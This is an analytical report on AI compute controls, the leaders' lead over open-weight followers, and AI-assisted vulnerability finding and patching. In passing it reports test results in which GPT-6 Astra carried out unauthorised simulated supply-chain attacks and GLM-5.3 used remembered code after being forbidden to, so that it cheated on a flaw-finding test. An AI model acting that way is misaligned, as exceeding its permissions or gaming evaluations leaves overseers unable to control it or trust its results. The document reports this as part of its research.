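Between the two dates, Anthropic sent six to seven new reports for every flaw that maintainers fixed. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. By November it had found nearly 38,000 possible flaws, and outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of them. Anthropic says the hard part used to be finding flaws and is now checking, reporting and fixing them.

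Some reports do not need a fix. The outside firms judged 94.2% of the flaws they checked to be real, but Anthropic sent well over half of its reports without that check. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Volunteers spent time on each of those 19, though one project may not be typical.

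*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, is harsher. VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed public list, and just 15 new ones between 8 September and 2 November. The figure of 217 is probably too low, because Anthropic updates that list rarely and in batches, and VulnCheck's own tally of published flaws credited to Anthropic is 442. The rise in duplicates is harder to dismiss. Over the same eight weeks, the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. VulnCheck says that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, told users of a similar pattern. If honest researchers keep finding the same flaws independently, criminals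 with similar tools can find them too.

But attackers ignore most flaws. VulnCheck knew of attacks using only 2 of the 442. Hackaday reports a similar proportion for software in general, where about 200 of this year's roughly 95,000 catalogued flaws are on the American government's list of flaws known to be used in attacks. The backlog of 4,458 therefore overstates the danger. However, such lists leave out attacks that nobody noticed, and better models could make it worth attacking flaws that attackers now ignore.

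A fix also protects only the people who install it. Releasing one can help attackers for a while, because it shows them where the flaw was. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google found at least one operation in which AI turned a newly released fix into a working attack without human help. Organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already using, according to a finding by the credit-rating agency Moody's that Poireault's magazine reported in October. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets some customers install fixes written by AI before its engineers have finished checking them. This saves time, but customers risk installing a bad fix.

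The plan's weakest point so far is fixing flaws and installing the fixes. This takes months, and the number of people who do the work has grown far less than the number of flaws reported to them. By contrast, leading developers found the dangerous capability, an outside institute tested it, and defenders got early access to it, all within a few weeks.

### Who pays for the defences

Pilz and colleagues warn that leading developers may not build defences on their own, and that governments may have to pay them to. Anthropic's programme, which Epoch AI describes as an initiative of more than $100 million, is a partial counterexample. But Anthropic also sells a security product to companies that will pay to protect their own code, and it helped them fix more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed to the companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes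 usually depend on volunteers.

The objection is strongest in biology, because no AI company earns much from stockpiling masks or tracking disease, and the leaders' models are also least likely to help there. Governments would have to fund those measures directly, and they have sometimes invested in advance. Bernardi and colleagues cite two American research agencies that paid for work on protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to get better at finding software flaws.

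Money may not be enough. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues attribute such delays to a lack of shared understanding, institutions too weak to act, and poor coordination between countries. A government that relies on the critical period needs institutions that are ready beforehand, because a few months is too little time to build them.

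### When the delay is too short, or the model is the danger

Toner accepts that adaptation may fail. Several threats could arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and political conflict. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. This would not require training a large new model, so compute controls would give no warning, and defenders would learn of the threat only after the time to prepare had passed.

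She also limits her argument to people misusing AI. She is much less confident that adaptation would help against models that people cannot control, because societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but no experience with machines smarter than their owners. Pilz and colleagues see three problems if capable models prove hard to control. Defenders couldn't safely use them. Careful leaders might slow down to work on safety, which would shrink their lead. And even if every leader recognised an uncontrollable model and refused to release it, cheaper training would eventually let somebody less careful build one.

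Some evidence already suggests that controlling AI models will be a problem in defensive work. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) puts the rates at 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. A hospital or power company that wants the best available defence would have to let such a model into its network.

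Pilz and colleagues accept that defence could fail, either because an ability heavily favours attackers or because the models themselves are uncontrollable. They think governments may then need ways to restrict development, including moratoria on particular areas of research, and should prepare these before knowing whether they will need them.

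## Whether the leaders' advantage shrinks or lasts

Pilz and colleagues expect the leading developers to keep reaching new capabilities first, while Gundlach and colleagues expect the leaders' advantage to fade. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, published in July 2026 by Alex Fogelson, Zachary Brown and three researchers who co-wrote the original "meek models" paper, shows that both groups can be right about the same models, because the advantage can vanish on one measure of a capability and keep growing on another. A government therefore has to know which measure matters for a particular danger before it can tell whether compute controls will still make a difference in ten years.

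### Two developers growing at different speeds

Fogelson and colleagues keep the setting of the earlier paper, in which the two developers start level, the follower's training budget stays fixed and the leader's grows every year. If the follower's effective compute grows a-fold a year and the leader's b-fold, then after t years they have

follower: a^t × C0
leader: b^t × C0

Here C0 is the effective compute both had at the start. The paper's estimates put a at about 3.8 and b at about 11.4, slightly lower than the 2025 figures. After ten years the leader has nearly 60,000 times as much effective compute as the follower. The follower moves along the leader's path at ln(3.8) / ln(11.4), or 55%, of the leader's speed, so after ten years it has the effective compute the leader had after five and a half.

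A measure of performance, P, turns effective compute into a number such as a test score. Fogelson and colleagues assume only that P changes smoothly and never falls as compute grows, since a developer whose bigger model turned out worse could keep the old one. The leader's advantage is then

gap(t) = P(b^t × C0) − P(a^t × C0)

They call a measure "meek" if this gap shrinks to zero for every pair of growth rates and every starting point, and "mighty" otherwise.

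### Measures with and without a maximum

On any measure with a maximum score, the gap between leader and follower always closes eventually, because it can never be larger than the follower's distance from the maximum, and that distance keeps shrinking. On an exam, for example, the leader gets close to 100% sooner but then has little room left to improve, while the follower's score keeps rising. This result doesn't depend on a scaling law. The earlier result about loss is a special case, because loss has a minimum.

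If a performance measure has no maximum, whether the leader's advantage lasts depends on how fast the measure grows with effective compute. Suppose it is logarithmic, rising by one unit each time effective compute grows tenfold. The leader gains about 1.06 units a year and the follower about 0.58, so the gap widens by almost half a unit every year.

Now take the logarithm again. The leader's total gain is always about 1.8 times the follower's, and a logarithm turns a constant ratio into a constant difference. On this scale, log log of compute, the leader ends up ahead by a fixed amount that never grows or shrinks. On any measure that rises more slowly still, the follower catches up. The exact condition for the gap to close on an unbounded measure is

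P(C) / log(log C) → 0 as C grows without limit

The theorem applies only to measures that grow fairly regularly. When such a measure is plotted against log log C, the slope of the curve must eventually only rise or only fall. This rules out a measure that keeps alternating between long stalls and sudden leaps.

| How the measure grows with effective compute C | The leader's advantage in the long run |
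|---|---|
| Towards a maximum | Closes |
| Without a maximum, but more slowly than log log C | Closes |
| In step with log log C | Settles at a constant |
| In step with log C | Widens by the same amount each year |
| As a power of C, such as its square root | Widens faster and faster |

The log log of compute grows extremely slowly. In base ten, compute has to rise from 10^10 to 10^100 operations for its log log to rise from 1 to 2. Every unbounded measure of training in the paper grows faster than that, so in practice the main question is whether a measure has a maximum.

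If both developers' compute grew more slowly, only as a power of time, the gap would still close on exactly the same measures, but it would take longer. For example, the follower's compute could grow with the square of time and the leader's with the fourth power.

### Test scores and error rates

Fogelson and colleagues pair measures that look almost interchangeable, but the leaders' advantage shrinks on one measure in each pair and lasts on the other. One pair is a model's test score and its number of errors, counted in powers of ten.

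Suppose a question needs T correct tokens in a row, and L is the model's loss above the floor. The model gets each token right with probability of roughly e^(−L), and the whole answer right with probability of roughly e^(−LT). When LT is small, the error rate is about LT, so errors fall in proportion to L. If L falls as compute^(−0.155), halving the errors takes 2^(1/0.155), or roughly 90, times the compute. Cutting them tenfold takes nearly three million times the compute.

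The table below starts both developers at 100 errors per 1,000 questions and applies the growth rates above.

| Years | Leader's errors per 1,000 | Follower's errors per 1,000 | Gap in test score | Follower's errors as a multiple of the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 27 | 48 | 2.2 points | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 12.6 | 1.0 point | 5.5 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.15 points | 30 |

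The gap between the leader's and follower's scores peaks after about three and a half years and then closes, but the ratio of the follower's errors to the leader's keeps growing. In year ten, a clinic that uses a model to draft letters, which a doctor reads before sending, would hardly notice the difference. A bank that let the model approve a million payments a day unchecked would face about 12,600 daily mistakes with the follower's model and 2,300 with the leader's.

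The factor of 90 is only a rough guide, because the calculation treats each token as a separate chance to fail, while real models sometimes notice and correct their mistakes. An index that combines many test scores supports the general picture. It rises roughly in step with the logarithm of compute, which suggests that models keep improving steadily even after their scores on a particular test stop rising.

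### Winning games and playing strength

Researchers who study games give each player a strength. A player's chance of winning is its share of the two players' combined strength, so a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. The Elo rating used in chess is this strength on a logarithmic scale. Studies of Hex, Connect Four, chess and Go found that a program's strength grows as a power of its compute.

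Suppose a chess champion has strength 1, the follower's program 1,000 and the leader's 100,000. The follower's program beats the champion 99.9% of the time and the leader's 99.999%, so the champion can't tell them apart. But when the two programs play each other, the leader's wins 99% of the games. Strength may have no upper limit, even though the win rate against a fixed opponent can't exceed 100%. Fogelson and colleagues point out that it was a surprise when a computer first beat Garry Kasparov, but any cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion.

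Performance can also have a ceiling. In a small game with a known perfect strategy, a program that plays perfectly can't improve, and frequent draws limit how far one player can pull ahead. It is much less clear whether hacking or military planning has anything like perfect play.

### One-hour tasks and the longest task

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks and then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. If a task has n steps and the model fails each step with probability ε, the longest task it can complete half the time has

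n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − ε)

steps. At a 1% failure rate that is 69 steps, and at 0.1% it is 693. The same improvement raises success on a ten-step task only from 90% to 99%.

Fogelson and colleagues plot both measures from METR's data. They start the leader and the follower at the same level at GPT-4's release in March 2023, double the leader's horizon every seven months, and move the follower along the same trend at 55% of the speed. The numbers below come from running their published formula.

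| Date | One-hour tasks completed by leader | One-hour tasks completed by follower | Leader's time horizon | Follower's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 12% | 12% | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| October 2026 | 84% | 50% | 7 hours | 1 hour |
| January 2030 | 99% | 86% | 320 hours | 8 hours |
| January 2035 | Nearly 100% | 99% | 121,000 hours | 220 hours |

The leader's advantage is larger and peaks later on longer tasks. On four-minute tasks it peaked at about 10 percentage points in early 2025. On one-hour tasks it peaks at 34 points around October 2026, and on four-hour tasks it peaks at 47 points around the end of 2027.

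The paper describes these curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts. The leading models' horizons have doubled more often than every seven months, so the leader's figure for 2026 is too low. The figure for 2035 is about 60 years of full-time work, which is too long to time a person doing.

Steps and errors also explain only part of METR's trend. Under the scaling law, the leader's errors would halve about every 1.8 years, and its horizon would double just as slowly. Most of the growth must therefore come from something else, and reinforcement learning and better software around the model are likely candidates. The horizon still has no maximum, but nobody knows how much of this extra growth a developer on a fixed budget would also get.

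### Spending more compute on each answer

A leader can also use more compute each time its model answers a question. Fogelson and colleagues find that this advantage usually fades. If a model tries a problem many times and checks each attempt, its pass rate rises towards a maximum. In board games, extra thinking time raises a program's Elo rating only up to a plateau. METR's time horizons have also shown sharply diminishing returns to extra computation on each task.

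But a leader may use its chips to do more tasks instead of thinking longer about each one. The paper leaves open what happens in that case. The amount of work done has no obvious ceiling, so a company with a thousand times the chips could keep a thousandfold advantage in output even if its model were no better than the follower's. That is a reason to treat limits on the scale of deployment separately from limits on training.

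### Contests that only the best model wins

Some rewards, which economists call positional, depend on rank alone. If a government gives a contract to the developer whose model scores highest on a test, the runner-up gets nothing, however close its score.

The theorems don't cover these contests, because P depends on one developer's compute while the result of a contest depends on everyone's. They also assume that performance changes smoothly with compute, but a tiny increase in compute can move a developer from second place to first. A follower could lose every contest while its model became almost indistinguishable from the leader's, because the leader is slightly ahead at any given date, even on a measure where the gap is closing.

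The contest has to be sensitive enough to detect the difference. If the two developers in year 20 of the error table took a 100-question test, both would get full marks about 85% of the time, and the buyer would have to choose on price. A trial of a million questions would expose about 1,600 errors by the follower and 50 by the leader. Fogelson and colleagues suggest using win rates or Elo ratings when luck affects the result.

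### What rankings and prices show so far

Evidence from real rankings is mixed. LM Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that the top model's lead in rating points over the 10th-, 20th- and 50th-ranked models on the site fell by 53%, 61% and 66% between July 2024 and September 2026.

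The shrinking lead on the Arena leaderboard is weak evidence about a developer with a fixed budget. Arena ratings, like Elo ratings, have no maximum, so a follower on a fixed budget should be falling further behind. But the developers on the leaderboard have been raising their budgets. More developers have also joined, which brings tenth place closer to first even if no individual follower gains on the leader. Voters may also be unable to recognise a better answer to an everyday question, which would limit how high ratings can go in practice.

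Raman and colleagues also offer a theory in which the gaps close, provided that returns to investment diminish and each developer improves most where it lags furthest behind. Their data fit the second condition quite well. A gap ten points larger in a category such as coding was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in the developer's next model. They don't claim that competition on the leaderboard caused the convergence.

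The measured gap between leaders and followers can also reopen when researchers replace a test with a harder one. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes how this happened in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. Open models had been catching up on questions such as school mathematics, which were too easy to show what the new model could do. Researchers switched to competition mathematics and expert-level questions, and OpenAI was ahead again. Followers can therefore appear to be catching up on old tests while a leader is ahead on the newest ones.

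Customers' spending is better evidence of which measure matters to them. In the newsletter Interconnects (2026), Nathan Lambert writes that people who use AI agents for programming and other complex work keep paying more for the best model because it lets them produce more. He says many businesses that automate a repetitive task instead choose a model that is good enough and keep it, because switching is expensive. He also expects that if scores stop rising, the leading companies will compete on speed or energy use, which would shift competition from a measure with an upper limit to ones with more room for improvement.

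Lambert expects the American companies with closed models to pull clearly ahead, but in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), he is surprised that their lead over open models had not grown, given how much more compute they had. Epoch AI found that this lead averaged 8 points on its own index, which has no maximum, in the first months of 2026. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap is substantial, but a single average can't show whether it is widening.

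### What this means for compute controls

If an export limit holds a rival to a tenth of the leader's effective compute and both otherwise grow at the same speed, the trend in METR's data implies that the rival's time horizon stays at about a third of the leader's. When the leader's model can complete 30-hour tasks, the rival's can complete 10-hour ones, and when the leader reaches 300 hours, the rival reaches about 100. Over the same period, the gap between their success rates on one-hour tasks falls from about 7 percentage points to about 1.

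Whether the limit has worked depends on what the government feared. If the harm is complete once a model can reliably do a one-hour task, the limit has delayed it by about a year. If the harm grows with the length of task a model can complete, the rival stays behind for as long as the limit holds it to that tenth. Fogelson and colleagues draw the same distinction for export controls in general, and add that on measures with an upper bound, a restricted country catches up even if its chips and algorithms improve more slowly than the leader's.

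The table applies this distinction to four dangers. The cyber examples and the biological example in the middle column come from the paper, and the other examples are this report's own.

| Danger | Harm complete at a fixed level | Harm that keeps growing or depends on an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Reproducing a known software flaw, automating a phishing campaign | Number of targets, speed of attack, adapting to active defenders |
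| Biological misuse | Guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon | Designing agents that defeat new countermeasures |
| Economic rivalry | Automating repetitive office work | Long research projects, markets that mostly reward the best product |
| Military rivalry | Recognising vehicles in photographs | Planning against an opponent with similar models |

#### Cyberattack

Cyberattack is the area where it is hardest to tell whether the leaders' advantage will shrink or last. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports a joint British and American assessment, from July 2026, of how Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, performed on a simulated attack. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished once in ten attempts, against six or seven for the strongest. Models like Kimi K3 should eventually finish every time, because the simulated network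 doesn't change. But the owners of a real network find and fix flaws, so an attacker's success depends on whether its model is better than the defender's.

Researchers disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from better models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves the question open, but notes that defenders in critical sectors need reliable tools and attackers don't. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents attacked and defended the same machines. The difference between attack and defence success was not statistically significant when a defence counted only if the service kept running. But both sides worked at the same time under the same rules, whereas a real hospital may take months to install a fix.

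*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that better defensive tools protect only organisations that invest in them, and that an attacker who invests something will beat a defender who invests nothing. A neglected hospital network therefore faces nearly all of the danger once a model can exploit old, known flaws, and compute controls can only delay that point. For a bank that buys the best available defence, the danger depends on how far attackers trail the leading developers, so controls that keep attackers further behind continue to help.

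#### Biological weapons

Biological misuse by novices fits the fixed-level pattern better than anything else in the table. Once a model can reliably guide someone through the difficult steps, a much better model adds little to the danger. Many developers will eventually have a model that can do this, which supports using the delay to prepare.

But if suppliers screen DNA orders more strictly or doctors get better vaccines, an attacker will need a more capable model than before. A state programme that wants entirely new biological agents might also keep benefiting from better models. Fogelson and colleagues list synthetic biology among the capabilities where the leaders' advantage could either shrink or last.

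#### Economic and military rivalry

Rivalry between countries looks more like a contest, so it is the strongest reason to expect compute controls to have lasting effects. A country that can run only last year's models may match its rival at most office work but still lose the markets where customers insist on the best.

Compute limits barely affect the small image-recognition models that armies already use. It is less certain how much a better model helps in war beyond recognising targets, since weapons, soldiers and supplies may limit an army more than the quality of its planning does. If so, a lasting lead in models might give only a small advantage on the battlefield.

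#### Many capable models at once

When followers catch up on a bounded measure, many developers end up with models of roughly the same ability. If one dangerous model is enough for a catastrophe, as Barnett assumes, the risk depends on the worst model, so more developers mean more danger. If well-controlled models can defend against the others, the average matters more, and having many capable models might even make people safer. The mathematics can't show which view is right, because the number of developers with such models is the same under both.

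### How long the long run is

The theorems describe the long run, and governments rarely plan that far ahead. A gap that eventually closes can widen for some time first. On the METR trend, the leader's advantage on four-hour tasks is still widening in late 2026, so for the next year or so the lead looks lasting even on this bounded measure. Conversely, a measure with no maximum may stop mattering once models are good enough that people no longer value further improvement.

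The leader's compute must also keep growing faster than the follower's, which depends on money. If revenue stops keeping up with the cost of larger training runs, the leader's spending will level off and the ratio of its compute to the follower's will stop growing. On a measure that rises with log C, the gap would then stay constant. The leader's time horizon would stay at the same multiple of the follower's.

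Fogelson and colleagues also assume that both developers get the same gains in hardware and algorithms. In reality, the leaders keep some methods private, which slows the follower down. The result still holds as long as the follower's effective compute keeps growing exponentially, but the follower's wait can become very long. If a small developer got only the small part of algorithmic progress that doesn't depend on scale, its effective compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of 3.8-fold. On the METR trend, its models would then complete 99% of one-hour tasks around 2063 instead of 2035.

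## How many months the leaders stay ahead

A government planning for next year needs to know how many months ahead the leading developers are now. Published answers range from nothing to several years, mainly because people use one word, "lag", for three different waits:

1. until another well-funded developer trains an equally good model;
2. until somebody can run an equally good model on cheap hardware;
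3. until somebody with a small budget can train an equally good model from scratch.

Only the third wait measures the access effect in the strict sense. A well-funded follower can end the first wait by spending more, even if training gets no cheaper. The second wait ends when a company publishes a good enough small model, which may have cost that company a lot to train. Most headlines about "the gap" concern the first wait, which researchers have also measured best.

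### How long well-funded followers take

Most measurements compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose developers don't publish the parameters. Closed developers also catch up with each other. OpenAI, for example, needed only weeks to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview on AISI's hacking tests. But nobody can withdraw a model after publishing its parameters, so the date when an open-weight model first matches the leader matters most for control.

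Three organisations produce most of the figures. Epoch AI rates models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and lists its other findings about the gap on its *Open-weight models* page. Its figure for hacking comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, covers only hacking. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, evaluated the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and, later, GLM-5.2, the second in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

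| Comparison | Date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, all subjects | June 2026 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, hacking | June 2026 | About 4 months | CAISI |
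| GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2, long simulated attacks | July 2026 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight models, questions about photographs of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.3, hacking index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

Epoch's figure of 4 months uses a generous definition of catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It recalculated the index many times from resampled test results and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch had required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the lag would have been 6 months.

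A cruder calculation gives an even longer lag. According to Epoch AI, the average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap equals about 7 months of progress. The same data support estimates from 4 to 7 months, and the best-known estimate is 4 months.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. A model may also stall halfway through one because it can't carry out a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill.

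AISI's method measures the lag on the day a follower releases its model, when the lag is shortest. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on hacking when it came out in mid-June, and six months behind by mid-August, when its successor GLM-5.3 came out. Epoch's daily average also counts the days between releases, when the lag grows.

Even for a single model, the estimated lead depends on the test. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that a model with abilities like Mythos Preview's had arrived within five months. Kumari (2026) gives the figures behind this claim in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. On ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic competes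 with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and has an interest in alarming people about open-weight rivals. But Epoch's estimate for the same model, 6 to 7 months, is not much longer.

Tests of different skills can disagree much more about how far ahead the leaders are. In July 2026, voters on the Arena website ranked Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, above the newest American models for designing web pages, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported. A week later, British and American testers reported in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* that Kimi K3 did not run its own code on the target in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

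### Why the published lags may be too short

Developers can tune their models to public tests, and trailing developers have more reason to do so because good scores attract customers to an unfamiliar model. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which fixed its list of tests before seeing any results, put the lag at about eight months.

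| Test | Public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition | Yes | 99% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing faults in real software | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| Rewriting a program in another language | No | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract visual puzzles | Partly | 79% | 46% |
| Difficult hacking puzzles | Yes | 71% | 32% |

V4 Pro looks nearly level on the first three tests and is far behind on the fourth and fifth. Tuning probably doesn't explain all of this, because the hacking puzzles are public too and V4 Pro did worst on those, with a score of 32% that CAISI estimated from part of the test. Difficulty explains at least some of the pattern, since nearly every good model now gets close to full marks in school mathematics.

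Models can also remember answers. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. In a separate test, the model reproduced remembered code even though Irregular had forbidden it. Closed models had also used remembered code, so memorization weakens confidence in all models' scores. It shortens the measured lag only if followers benefit from it more than leaders do. Epoch AI thinks they may, because open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests.

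The leaders' best models may also be missing from the comparison. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, and leading companies sometimes withhold a model for safety or commercial reasons. CAISI did get access to Mythos Preview, which scored 57% on ExploitBench, against 41% for GPT-5.5, the best publicly available model, and 21% for GLM-5.2. Comparing only public models would have shown a 20-point lead over GLM-5.2 instead of a 36-point lead.

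AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not spend time getting the best out of them. This would make the leaders' advantage look longer than it is, but the effect is probably small next to those of tuning and missing models, which make it look shorter. For demanding work, six to eight months seems a better guess than three or four.

### How long until cheap hardware can run an equal model

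In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500, Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch warned, in text reproduced by Longterm Wiki, that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

There is little newer evidence. Tunguz, an investor, wrote in 2026 that Google's small Gemma 4 model matched GPT-4o while running on a phone, 23 months after GPT-4o came out. He relied on a single programming test that is too easy to distinguish good models from one another. A phone is also far weaker than a gaming card, so the 23-month gap doesn't mean that Epoch's lag has grown.

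The strongest open-weight models need much more computing power than a gaming card provides. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips, including H200s, and a hobbyist would have to rent too, but renting is affordable. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Companies may set such prices below cost to win customers, and V4 Pro also completed less of the attack.

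Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least 3.3-fold a year, with large differences between tasks. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the five- to tenfold yearly fall in the cost of completing a test partly to economic forces, so prices can fall without technical progress.

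Leading developers cause much of this decline. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, scored 149 on Epoch's index, almost as high as the 150 that OpenAI's flagship GPT-5 had scored seven months earlier. Across seven tests, CAISI found that V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini. Customers who want last year's level of capability cheaply can therefore often buy it from a leading developer, subject to that developer's terms.

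### How long until a small budget can train an equal model

Researchers rarely measure the third wait directly, because a small developer who can download a good model has little reason to train one. The clearest case is Karpathy's copy of GPT-2, which he trained seven years after the original for $73, about 590 times less. If the amount of training a dollar buys grows 3.92-fold a year (g = 3.92), the lag formula predicts a wait of under five years. Either training got cheaper more slowly than that, or a $73 copy was possible earlier and nobody tried hard enough to make one.

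For larger models, Epoch's data list estimates of training compute beside index scores. The pairs below come from its May 2026 data.

| First model | Operations | Score | Later model | Operations | Score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 | 21 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 | 3 months |
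| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | Qwen3-235B, July 2025 version | 4.8 × 10^24 | 146 | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | 6 months |

Epoch marks the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, and the last two followers scored slightly lower than their paired leaders. Still, followers repeatedly came close to a leader's score with 6 to 100 times fewer operations. At Gundlach and colleagues' price of 10^17 operations per dollar, the four later runs cost between about $33 million and $58 million. That is cheap for a frontier company but far more than a university group could afford, so these pairs, too, show what well-funded followers can do.

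At the same price, GPT-4's operations would cost $210 million, or 210 times a budget of $1 million. The formula puts a developer with $1 million at GPT-4's level about 3.9 years after March 2023 if g is 3.92, 2.5 years after if g is 8.4, and 1.2 years after if g is 84. The 1.2-year estimate looks wrong. In June 2024, 1.3 years after GPT-4, Google released Gemma 2 9B, which took 4.3 × 10^23 operations, worth more than $4 million at that price. It scored 119.5, below both the original GPT-4 and the June 2023 version, which scored 122. One model is not proof that nobody could have done better, but the wait for a developer with $1 million appears to last years.

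### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ twentyfold

The value of g depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve, and researchers give three quite different answers.

| Yearly fall in operations needed | How researchers estimated it | g, with hardware improving 1.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| About 3-fold | They compared how many operations 231 models, from 2012 to 2023, needed for the same performance | 3.92 (using 2.8) |
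| About 6-fold | They separated the effect of extra training compute from the effect of better software in the index scores of frontier models | 8.4 |
| 16- to 60-fold | They compared the first model to reach a score with later models that reached it using fewer operations | 22 to 84 |

Epoch AI estimated the 6-fold figure with a statistical model, attributing to software any rise in frontier scores that extra training compute can't explain. The scores come from tests of reasoning, programming and other skills. The 3-fold estimate covers an earlier period, before companies trained models to reason at length. Much of what developers have learned since then improves test scores without making a model much better at predicting text, and that alone could explain why the 6-fold figure is twice as high.

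The highest figures, including the 60-fold rate at the top of Barnett's range, describe followers catching up with the first developer to reach a score. That first developer has usually spent compute on mistakes, has not yet trimmed its method, and may have built a larger model than it needed. A follower knows that the score is possible and can often learn how to reach it. Grok 4 and Qwen3 are an extreme example. Grok 4 used far more compute than that score required, since algorithms did not improve a hundredfold in two weeks.

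A rate of savings that depends on how much compute the leader wasted will vary widely. Training compute fell elevenfold from GPT-5 to Kimi K2.5 in under six months, which would be about 170-fold over a year, but it fell only about 3-fold a year from GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3 (though V3 also scored higher). A reasoning model can also get a good score from a modest training run by doing more computation on every question, so a fall in training compute overstates the fall in total compute.

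The frontier estimates are therefore the right ones for predicting how far a leader gets with a given budget, while the catch-up estimates are better for predicting when a capable company will match a known score. Neither describes a developer with $1 million very well. For that case, the evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma points to the slower end of the range.

### What the lags imply about followers' budgets

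The lag formula also gives the cost ratio when the lag is known. If a follower matches a leader after L years, the leader's original run cost g^L times as much as the follower's.

| Lag | g = 3.92 | g = 8.4 | g = 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 4 months | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| 8 months | 2.5 | 4.1 | 19 |

These ratios compare the follower's run with the leader's earlier run. If the leader's spending grows 3.57-fold a year, then at g = 3.92 a 4-month lag means the leader spends about 2.4 times as much as the follower on any given date.

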